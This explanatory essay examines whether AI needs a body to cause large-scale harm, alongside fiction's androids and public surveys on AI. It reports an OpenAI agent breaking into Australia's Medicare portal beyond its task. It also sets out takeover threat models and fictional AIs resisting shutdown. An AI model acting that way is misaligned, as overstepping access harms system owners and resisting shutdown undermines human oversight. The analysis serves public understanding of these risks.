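In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the AI need not be cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so its owner could afterwards use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky compares them to a vast number of skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He leaves aside why AI systems might try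 this, and claims only that they could succeed if they worked together.

The argument has three premises:

1. Software can reach money, computer networks and people.
2. People and connected machines will act for it.
3. What they do for it is enough to cause large-scale harm.

An AI system that controls a valve or a drone has a body in the sense used here. The claim is that a dangerous system need not start with a body, and that any body it acquires need not be a robot. "Large-scale harm" covers both a disaster that kills many people or disables a country's services and a permanent loss of human control.

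### The Medicare breach

The best-documented case of an AI system entering a network without permission took place early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it found a flaw there that let it run instructions on the server without an account. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

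OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept its access. The portal held only aggregated figures, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who studies existential risk at Cambridge, said the breach appeared to be a significant escalation from other recent incidents, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

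OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach is more troubling than the data involved. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but the company did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff found the message a day and a half later. The government's own systems had missed the intrusion for 83 days. Australia now plans to set up an AI regulator and make AI companies report such incidents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

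The breach is good evidence that an AI agent can get into a network that its operator never meant it to enter. But the portal was an old system, and breaking into it doesn't show that an agent could take control of a power station. The breach also isn't evidence that an AI could get rich by trading. To do that, it would have to beat financial firms that use AI themselves, so that part of the argument depends on one system being far ahead of its rivals.

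### Maven and the school in Minab

At the start of the American war on Iran, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence to help staff find and rank targets. The software had an advisory role, and people carried out the strikes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

On that first day, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab and killed 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission puts the total death toll at more than 150. The school's land had once belonged to a military compound, but walls had separated the two for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected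 to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site.

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account depends on what officials told reporters. They blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians, and an order for an overwhelming assault that left less time to check targets. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials also said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir responds that others were responsible for the data and for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software failed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says people kept final authority over what to attack and when. No published reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school by itself.

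The officials and Palantir could both be right, because software can work as its maker intended while its users wrongly assume it checks something it doesn't. Palantir has since built tools to look for such inconsistencies, so the check was probably feasible. Whether its absence was Palantir's fault or the Pentagon's depends on what the Pentagon asked for and what it led its staff to expect. The UN mission assigned responsibility to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The US government denies this, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

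Maven could not launch a missile, so the strike is strong evidence that software without weapons can contribute to mass killing through the people it advises. It is also strong evidence that human approval is a weak check when people are hurried and trust the data. A Ukrainian drone developer makes a similar point in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), calling this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The strike is much weaker evidence that an AI could get people to serve its own purposes, because the commanders already wanted to attack Iranian forces and used Maven to do it faster.

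### How many helpers a plan needs

Recruiting people for a plan they would oppose is harder than advising people who already want to act. A courier hired by a chatbot can ask what is in the parcel. The Future of Life Institute's answer is that helpers may not know what they are part of, but a plan that needs many helpers gives many people a chance to find out. If each of n people independently has a probability p of noticing something wrong and reporting it, the probability that nobody does is

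(1 − p)ⁿ

If each person involved in a plan independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, a plan that involves 10 people has a 90% chance of going unreported. For 100 people the chance is 37%, and for 500 it is under 1%. In practice, people talk to each other and may all believe the same cover story, so their decisions are not independent. A report also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's warning about Medicare went unread for a day and a half. Still, a plan that needs a large workforce is much more likely to be discovered than one that needs a handful of people.

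Some kinds of harm require very few robots. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The attack involved no AI or robots, yet the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. It crippled the shipping company Maersk, whose staff then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in about ten days. Software alone can therefore cause a disaster, but people were able to repair the damage from this one because they still controlled the buildings, power and spare parts.

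### Chips, power stations and mines

An AI system that meant to take permanent control would have to keep running after its attack. Its chips would fail one by one, power stations would need fuel and repairs, and new parts would have to come from mines and factories that employ millions of people. Without robots, an AI that killed those people would soon stop working. If it kept them alive, it would depend on workers who could go on strike or turn off the power. This is the hardest objection to the argument that an AI needs no body, because even a far more intelligent system would still need someone to do physical repairs.

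The objection applies only to an AI that plans for its own future. A faulty system has no such reason to hold back, and neither does a person who uses AI to help make a weapon and doesn't care what happens next. The workers would also have to know that something was wrong and agree on what to do. And if hospitals, banks and power grids had come to rely on the same AI, turning it off would hurt the people who did it.

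Karnofsky accepts that the ability to shut down servers would hinder hostile AI systems, but he takes little comfort from it. He expects companies to deploy AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, possibly giving it control of large numbers of robots and weapons. On this view, people will themselves give AI the bodies it now lacks.

### Robots that build robots

In its 2025 work on an "industrial explosion", the research organisation Forethought described how AI's dependence on human labour might end. AI systems would first tell human workers what to build and how. Robots would then take over the work, including making more robots.

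In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast the robot stage could go. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, and says current systems are not close to it. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate machinery, and that the machinery would be cheap. A $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in 42 days.

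Binder's growth estimate comes from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns. He adds the robots and chips needed to replace all the workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. In his model, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes and a new factory needs workers to run it.

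The result depends on how much of its output the automated economy reinvests. In the simplest version,

doubling time = ln 2 / (s × r)

where s is the share reinvested and r is the yearly growth rate if everything is reinvested. Halving s doubles the time. Binder gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which by this formula means 10 months for one that reinvests everything.

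Getting started would take longer. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years for overall production and about four years for electricity generation. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider a case where demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and people still run the factories. They think makers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current world production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids.

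Making ten million humanoids a year would also require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Since billions of people do physical work, AI systems would probably need human labour for years after capable robots appeared. Denain and Rivière don't account for robots helping to build more robots, which would shorten the later part of that period but not the beginning.

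Production of advanced chips may be harder to scale up than production of gears. One reader of *The AI industrial explosion*, a longer version of Binder's argument, suggested that doubling chip output every year might be the main bottleneck, but still expected a fairly fast explosion. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. Their result supports the objection about human hands, because it suggests that a brilliant AI confined to a data centre might not transform the physical economy until it had machines that could make more machines.

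### How quickly the dependence could end

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise the belief that superintelligence would easily remove such bottlenecks, and say that many AI company chiefs and some of the industry's fiercest critics hold it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

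Narayanan says in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that he expects the biggest changes to take "decades, not months or years". His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, recalls a Silicon Valley figure pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there within 18 months, but they were not doing so in 2026.

Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so he considers a delay of a few years unimportant. He also thinks machines that can do a person's job would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. Regulation might not stop the robots either, because any country that allowed them would become much richer than its neighbours.

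Binder's tables include steel and electricity but not planning disputes or safety approvals, so a yearly doubling is better read as an estimate of what is physically possible than as a forecast. A few extra years would also matter a great deal to anyone trying to prepare, because governments could still decide which factories run without people and who can shut them down. Binder's strongest point is that one permissive country might be enough. That country would need only a complete enough set of industries within its reach, even if many hospitals and law firms around the world kept working as they do now.

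Slow adoption gives much less protection against cyberattacks. No organisation had to change how it worked before OpenAI's agent could enter the Medicare portal.

### What a body adds

Perlo, Robey and Barez (2025), in *Embodied AI*, divide the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world into physical, informational, economic and social ones. They conclude that existing rules for industrial robots and driverless cars do not cover all of these risks, and recommend mandatory testing and certification and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, calls slow regulation the biggest risk of such systems.

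The most obvious risk a body adds is direct injury. A chatbot's bad advice usually causes physical harm only if someone follows it, so a sensible user may prevent the harm. A robot's wrong movement can hurt someone immediately, for example if a walking robot falls on a person or a robot arm closes on a hand. Deliberate misuse also becomes more dangerous, because a trick that gets a chatbot to write a threat could get a robot to assault someone.

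A home robot also takes cameras and microphones into bedrooms and bathrooms. Phones already do this, but they can't follow someone upstairs, open a drawer or unlock the front door. If a robot sends its video to a data centre, a thief who breaks into the account can see inside the house, and a government with access to the maker's servers could see inside thousands of homes.

The most serious danger that robots add may be force that doesn't depend on soldiers' consent. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Armed robots would remove that check if they obeyed whoever controlled their software. Binder adds that governments have always needed their citizens as soldiers and taxpayers, which gives citizens some power over them. A state with automated factories and weapons might no longer need its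 citizens for either role, much as rulers who live on oil money can already ignore their people. This danger comes from the people in command as much as from AI, and it applies to military drones at least as much as to humanoids.

Human consent is a safeguard only when people know what they are consenting to. The Americans who launched the missiles at Minab could have refused, but nothing in the database gave them a reason to.

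### One model in three places

Suppose an operator connects the same model to a chat window, a humanoid robot in someone's home, and the power grid described earlier, where it reads 10,000 meters and can operate 200 switches, and the same fault makes it start to act harmfully in all three places.

| | Chat window | Humanoid at home | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everyone who uses it | One household | Everyone supplied through the 200 switches |
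| Speed | As fast as people read and act | About as fast as a person moves | A fraction of a second |
| How to stop it | Withdraw the model from the service | Cut the robot's power | Disconnect the model and return to older controls |
| What can go wrong when stopping it | Other companies may run copies | The robot may fall on someone | Staff may no longer know how to run the grid without it |
| Harm that remains | Advice that people have already followed | Injuries and damage in one place | A blackout that may take hours or days to reverse |

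A single humanoid is less dangerous to a country than either of the other two systems, though it is the most dangerous to a person standing next to it. A fleet of humanoids would be more dangerous to a country, because one faulty update could affect thousands of homes at once. The grid controller could do the most damage before anyone reacted, so its safety depends most on protective relays and other automatic limits.

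The chat window looks the safest because a person has to act on every answer. But if the operator gives the model a web browser, it can act on websites without anyone reading its output first. The operator can remove the browser in seconds, but only after noticing that something is wrong, which took OpenAI up to 54 days in the Medicare case.

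## How robots in fiction differ from real machines

Fiction has its own versions of the chat window, the household robot and the grid controller. In the film *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with a voice on his phone. In the television series *Humans*, families buy android servants, and in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a computer takes charge of nuclear missiles. People still usually picture AI as an android, although writers have imagined machines without human bodies for more than a century.

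### From artificial workers to talking spaceships

Artificial servants are almost as old as literature. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* starts with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges golden women to help him move around his workshop.

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. His robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal, and a factory sells them as cheap labour. They rebel and kill everyone except one builder, then discover that they can't make more robots because a woman at the factory has burned the recipe. Čapek anticipated the problem an AI would face in maintaining its machines after a takeover.

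In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), an inventor gives a metal robot the face of Maria, a preacher whom the city's workers trust. The robot's human shape matters to the plot because it lets the robot pass for Maria and talk the workers into wrecking the machines that keep their homes from flooding.

Isaac Asimov's robots, which first appeared around 1940, follow three laws. They must not harm people or let them come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI at Cambridge, calls the laws a storytelling device, since there would be no story if they worked perfectly. The last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) is about "Machines" that are stationary computers rather than androids, which run the world economy and quietly push aside the people who oppose them.

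E. M. Forster had gone further in *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which people live underground and depend on one vast machine for air, food and conversation. The machine can be violent, as when its repair equipment drags back a man who has climbed to the surface. But it breaks down rather than rebels, and nobody remembers how to live without it.

Several of the best-known AIs on screen have no human shape either:

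| AI | Where its computer is | How it acts on the world |
|---|---|---|
| HAL 9000, *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | In a room on a spaceship | Doors, life support and a small pod with arms |
| Colossus, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | Inside a mountain | Missiles, and people it threatens |
| WOPR, *WarGames* (1983) | In a military command centre | Warning screens and missile launch controls |
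| Skynet, *The Terminator* (1984) | In a defence network | Missiles, tanks, aircraft and androids |
| Samantha, *Her* (2013) | Never shown | A voice, email and a woman who offers to act as her body |

HAL has a body in a weak sense, because it controls the ship. It kills three hibernating astronauts by switching off their life support. Colossus has no hands, so it threatens to launch missiles unless people build what it wants.

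Skynet attacks first with nuclear missiles, then with an army that includes tanks, aircraft, and metal skeletons that walk like people. Some of these skeletons are covered in living flesh so that they can get past the guards of underground shelters.

### Counting fictional AIs

*Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) analysed 115 AIs from works published between 1912 and 2019. Seven members of Japan's association of science fiction writers, six of them critics, helped choose the AIs. Two experts rated each AI from 0 to 1 on features such as human shape, consciousness and connection to a network, and their ratings agreed closely (kappa = 0.86). A clustering program then sorted the AIs into four groups.

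| Type | Number | Human shape (average) | Network connection (average) | Most common task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | 0.89 | 0.07 | Housework | Astro Boy |
| Buddy | 26 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Military work | HAL 9000 |
| Infrastructure | 25 | 0.43 | 0.98 | Managing facilities | Skynet |
| Machine | 18 | 0.17 | 0.11 | Varied | The Robot Mother in *The Mechanical Mice* |

The human type is the largest, but 60% of the AIs belong to the other three. Its share has also fallen, from 7 of the 12 AIs from before 1946 to 32 of the 74 from the next 50 years and only 7 of the 29 since 1996. Over the same periods, the number of infrastructure AIs went from none to 14 and then 11, making them the largest group since 1996. The paper gives slightly different totals for these periods elsewhere, so the trend is approximate.

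The android seems more dominant than these figures suggest, partly because the experts chose the AIs for variety. When several were alike, they kept only the original, so an android with a hundred imitations would count once. Also, 93 of the 115 AIs first appeared in novels and only seven in films, so the sample is a good guide to what writers have imagined but not to what most people have watched.

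The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, finds a strong tendency to imagine intelligent machines in human form. They often have exaggerated male or female bodies, like the muscular Terminator and the beautiful Ava of *Ex Machina*. The report also describes a notable sub-genre about AIs without bodies, including the Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts and concentrates on the English-speaking West. Japanese fiction also mostly gives AI a body, but more often portrays it as a friend or a tool than as a servant.

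These findings are based on expert judgement rather than a count, but they don't conflict with Osawa's figures. A few famous androids can dominate people's memories even if most fictional AIs are not androids. Even AIs on screen are more varied than their reputation suggests. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Gendered AI* (2019) sorts them into categories that include buildings, vehicles, animal-shaped robots and AIs with no body.

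### Pictures in the news

Journalists have to illustrate software that has no appearance. In the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem explains that newsrooms rely on stock photo libraries, which offer little except blue brains, cyborgs and robots touching screens of code. Writers rarely choose the pictures for their own articles, and the people who do are often short of time. She compares putting a robot above a story about language models to illustrating an article about apples with a pear.

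The Royal Society report found that many British news outlets used the Terminator to illustrate stories about AI safety. According to Reason's *The Terminator*, OpenAI head Sam Altman complained in 2023 that every article about the company in its early days had used the same Terminator photo.

Early image generators made the problem worse. AI Snake Oil's *Generative AI models generate AI hype* describes a test of the newly released Stable Diffusion. The testers gave it four prompts about artificial intelligence and made 20 pictures from each. For every prompt, more than 90% of the pictures contained human-like figures, compared with 11 of the first 20 results on the stock photo site Shutterstock. When the testers asked for "machine learning" instead, the robots disappeared, so the generator had probably learned to associate the phrase "artificial intelligence" with androids.

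The best count of published news pictures finds far fewer robots. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, by Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, coded 818 images from six German quality newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Share of objects pictured | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
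| Computers | 9% | 13% |

In the German study of pictures published with newspaper articles on AI, robots appeared mainly with articles about robotics or related methods, or about AI in general. Only 8% of the pictures for articles on generative AI showed a robot. Most of the people pictured were scientists, managers, artists and others who featured in the articles. This evidence covers serious newspapers in one country. According to the same study, *The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an automated analysis of AI news images from 2015 to 2019, found robots to be the most common kind of picture.

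Of the 67 robots that German editors did picture in 2022/23, however, 97% had a human-like form, up from 80% in 2019. By contrast, factories in 2025 still installed dozens of industrial robots for every humanoid shipped.

Dihal and Duarte (2023) based their guide, *Better Images of AI*, on discussions with over 100 experts. They advise editors to show the particular technology in a story and the people who make or use it. They warn that pictures of androids with guns mislead people about what autonomous weapons look like. The Harpy, one such weapon, is a small aircraft. They also advise editors to avoid pictures of humanoids because robots that use AI tend not to look human. That advice needs an exception for stories about the humanoids that now sort parts in car factories, since a photograph of one would be accurate.

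Pictures of androids also tend to portray AI as white. For *The Whiteness of AI*, Cave and Dihal (2020) searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" in April 2020, using an anonymous browser to keep their search history from affecting the results. Many of the top pictures were abstract, but the two with human hands showed white people's hands, and the two with humanoid robots showed white robots. Cave and Dihal argue that people in Western culture associate intelligence, professional work and power with white people, and so imagine intelligent machines as white.

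Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) offers a simpler explanation, that most robots have plastic surfaces and plastic is naturally white. This could explain a robot's colour but not its facial features, or why white actors play the androids in *Blade Runner* and *Ex Machina*. Cave and Dihal also point out that white writers have often given aliens the features of other races, so they did not make every character look like themselves. Four pictures are very little evidence, though, and the paper's account of why AI is white is an interpretation that no search can confirm.

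### Why drama prefers a human body

The Royal Society report gives three reasons why intelligent machines in fiction look human. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, including gods and angels, in human form. Fictional machines often do human jobs, as the translator C-3PO does in *Star Wars*. Film and television also need bodies to show on screen.

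The third reason is the most convincing for films. The philosopher and AI researcher Shanahan (2025) points out in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that people can easily imagine minds without bodies, because religion and folklore are full of them. But a director needs something to film. An actor can play an android with little more than make-up, talk with the other characters and show with a glance what the character wants. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a machine's face, voice and physical presence affect viewers in a way that abstract arguments about consciousness do not.

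Films often give bodiless AIs human features. HAL has a calm voice and a red camera lens that the director can cut to like a face. Samantha has Scarlett Johansson's voice, and the security programs in *The Matrix* wear suits and sunglasses. A novelist can describe a warship's thoughts without showing anything. This may be why so many of the AIs in Osawa's sample, drawn mostly from novels, are not androids, though seven films are too few to test this explanation.

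Stories also need conflict, and an android is an enemy that a person can fight. At the end of *The Terminator*, Sarah Connor crushes the machine in a hydraulic press. A film about engineers spending six weeks removing bad software from a thousand computers would be more realistic but hard to sell. The Royal Society report adds that a world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull story, and that studios prefer to fund films that resemble earlier successes. Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* links the many superpowered robots in recent franchises to the demand for spectacle that draws people from streaming to cinemas.

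### Film androids and real machines compared

| | Typical film android | Real machines in 2026 | An exception in fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Human | Cars, drones, arms, buildings and some humanoids | HAL's spaceship |
| Location of the mind | In the head | In the machine, a data centre or both | Skynet in *Terminator 3* |
| Number of bodies | One | One model can run many machines | Colossus |
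| Power supply | Rarely mentioned | A battery that lasts hours, or the mains | WALL-E, who recharges in the sun |
| Order in which skills arrive | Movement first, feelings and humour last | Conversation first, skilled hands last | HAL, which talks well but has no hands of its own |
| Motive | Freedom, survival or revenge | A task that people set | WOPR, which is trying to win a game |

**Location and number.** Shanahan writes that today's language models have no single, confined body through which they perceive and act. The *Terminator* films moved toward a similar idea. In the second, the heroes try to prevent Skynet by destroying a laboratory and its chips. In the third, they learn that Skynet is software spread across ordinary computers, with no core to shut down. Samantha, the AI in *Her*, is closest to a modern chatbot. She tells the hero that she is talking to 8,316 other people at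 the same time as him. A real chatbot also holds many conversations at once, but it normally runs them separately, so none of them includes what was said in all the others.

In *Terminator 2*, the android says its power cell will last 120 years. The small humanoid X2-N draws about 180 watts when walking. At that rate, walking non-stop for 120 years would take about 189,000 kilowatt-hours. A good lithium battery stores a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, so the robot would need one weighing more than 750 tonnes. A real Terminator would need to stop and recharge several times a day, and its enemies could cut off the electricity.

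Film androids usually run, fight and handle tools perfectly but are baffled by jokes and tears. Real AI has developed these abilities in nearly the opposite order, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. Language models can discuss grief or write a comic poem, but they still fail to load a washing machine when controlling a simulated humanoid. An AI system may therefore become good at persuading people long before it can overpower them, so the false Maria of *Metropolis*, who incites workers to revolt, is a better model than the Terminator.

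**Motive.** The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was looking for data on medical spending, and nothing in the published account suggests that it wanted freedom or revenge. WOPR, the computer in *WarGames*, is a good fictional example of this kind of failure. It nearly starts a nuclear war because it is trying to win a game and does not distinguish the game from reality. Much of the harm from real AI also depends on its users' motives, which a story about a rebellious android can easily leave out.

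### Is AI risk "like *Terminator*"?

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe often dislike being compared to *The Terminator*. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories in which robots come to hate humans and arrive with guns had damaged work on AI risk. In a 2018 conversation, the writer Sam Harris dismissed armies of spontaneously malicious robots as a "cartoon fear". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, complained about journalists who put the Terminator on every article.

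The blogger skluug, who collected these remarks in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the comparison is fair. The essay reduces the case for worrying about AI to two claims: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Both are true of Skynet, which does not hate anyone. In the first film, it decides to exterminate people because it sees them as a threat. In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to switch it off.

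Systems with very different goals may all have reason to stay switched on and gain resources, because both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence. HAL behaves similarly when it turns on the crew after they discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks disconnection would endanger the mission. It is therefore mostly wrong to say that these films are about hatred, although that description does fit AM, the computer that tortures the last survivors of humanity in Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*.

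The essay accepts that *Terminator* is unrealistic in some ways. Time travel is absurd, and the war between people and machines is too even, because there would be no film if people had no chance. A superintelligent AI might win far more easily, which would make the real danger similar to the one in the film but worse. The AI would still need supplies and repairs.

Some researchers expect a slower loss of control, spread across many systems. In a Vox article, Dylan Matthews used two scenarios from the AI researcher Paul Christiano to argue that an AI disaster would be creepier than *Terminator*. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he also meant resources in general, and that control of the military was a central example. Even this scenario, which Matthews used as a contrast to the film, could therefore end with machines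 in command of weapons.

The essay's defence works much better for Skynet than for the android in the film's title. *The Terminator* explains Skynet in a few lines and spends most of its time on a single machine that a brave person can outrun, shoot and crush. Anyone who takes that part literally would look for danger in robot factories, expect to see it coming, and pay less attention to a company that gives software access to power grids or military networks. The trouble in the film starts with that kind of access.

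Both sides could agree that the loss of control is a real concern and that robot soldiers are not essential to it. The Royal Society report describes an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control, or its loss, was a recurring theme in films about AI. Reason's review argues instead that experts consider homicidal AI a remote prospect and that the film makes people more afraid than they should be. But experts disagree about how remote the prospect is, and the film's faults as a picture of AI do not settle that question.

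### Metaphors and forecasts

The political scientist Isabella Hermann objects to checking such films against reality. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), she argues that science fiction is drama, not an attempt to forecast technology. Writers make AI human-like or independent because the story needs it, and she says such AI works best as a metaphor for human and political problems. In her view, people who take fictional androids literally get a distorted idea of what the technology can do and overlook harms from existing AI, such as surveillance and discrimination by governments and companies.

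Many android stories fit this reading. *R.U.R.* is about factory labour. In *Blade Runner*, artificial people escape from servitude, and Cave and Dihal describe the film as modelled on stories of slave rebellions. Osawa and colleagues independently conclude that most human-type AIs are metaphors for people. They also say that science fiction shows what the public imagines rather than what will happen.

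Hermann's argument is less convincing for *Colossus* and *WarGames*. Whatever else they stand for, both are about whether to let computers control nuclear missiles, a decision governments really face. AI that acts on its own is also no longer only a dramatic device, as the Medicare breach showed five years after her article appeared.

Some stories have also anticipated real technology. In Shinichi Hoshi's *Voice Net* (1970), an AI made of telephone networks provides recommendations and ratings much like those on today's internet. A story like this can draw attention to a possibility without giving any reason to think it likely. Successful predictions are easy to pick out afterwards, but a reader in 1970 could not tell from the book that this idea would come true and others would not.

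Osawa and colleagues suggest choosing stories to match the system under discussion. *Yukikaze*, about a pilot and an intelligent combat aircraft, suits a debate about autonomous weapons. For AI that runs public services, they recommend Satoshi Hase's novel *Beatless*, which is about who is responsible for the decisions of an AI that has become part of society's infrastructure. Even in that novel, the AI deals with people through an android that looks like a young woman.

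## Whether fiction changes what the public expects of AI

A film can be wrong about AI without misleading anyone, because viewers know it is fiction. The complaint that fiction has distorted public opinion about AI combines three claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| People picture AI as robots | Answers to an open question, asked before anyone defines AI for them |
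| They got the picture from fiction | A difference between people who know the stories and people who don't, with other causes ruled out |
| The picture changes what they fear or support | An experiment that shows the picture to some people, chosen at random, and not to others |

### What comes to mind

For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to match the UK population. The survey asked the 85% who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. A quarter mentioned robots, while 42% described computers doing mental work such as learning or making decisions. The paper's summary says that 25% thought AI "meant robots", which slightly overstates the result, since some may have mentioned robots only as an example.

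In two American surveys from spring 2020, many respondents associated AI with robots. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 adults for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 29% mentioned robots and 13% computers. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked 1,222 people for a single word about AI, and 37% chose "robot", "android" or something similar.

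But a first association is weaker than a belief. When Nader and colleagues asked people directly whether they thought of AI as having a body, only 16% said yes, 19% said no, and 51% said it depended on the context. About 77% also recognised that digital assistants use AI. Many people who say "robot" when asked for one word evidently know that AI takes other forms.

A good definition of AI can also make people less likely to see it as a thinking being. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a test of several definitions. The two best made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to focus on it as sentient or conscious. But only 21% of all participants said their understanding of AI had changed.

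### Eight hopes and fears

Cave and colleagues then gave people a definition of AI and eight statements about its future, four hopeful and four fearful. People rated how they felt about each statement and how likely they thought it was, both on ten-point scales. The table includes only strong answers, those in the top or bottom three points of a scale.

| AI might... | Had heard this | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
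|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Make us prefer AI company to human company | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
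| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

Two of the hopeful statements, about friends and weapons, worried more people than they excited. The statement closest to a robot uprising mentions computers rather than robots, yet 45% were strongly concerned about it. People can therefore fear losing control to AI without being asked about robots. Slightly more were concerned about AI replacing people at work or in their social lives, though those two statements overlapped because of a drafting mistake.

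### Where people say they learned about AI

Few people name a film when they describe AI. Only 14 of the 622 British answers mentioned fiction, and two named *The Terminator*. In the American survey by Brewer and colleagues, 11% mentioned science fiction. But people often forget where an idea came from, so fiction has probably influenced more people than mention it. Counting everyone who mentioned robots would overestimate that influence, because people also see robots in factories, shops and the news.

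The British survey offers some evidence against newspapers as the main source. Tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator, yet people in lower social grades were less likely than those in higher grades to have heard that computers might become more powerful than humans (39% against 47%). Cave and colleagues call this surprising.

Nader and colleagues studied the influence of entertainment more directly. They first showed clips from films including *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Her* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Even after watching the clips, participants talked more about bias, privacy and surveillance than about the end of the world. The researchers used these discussions to write their national survey.

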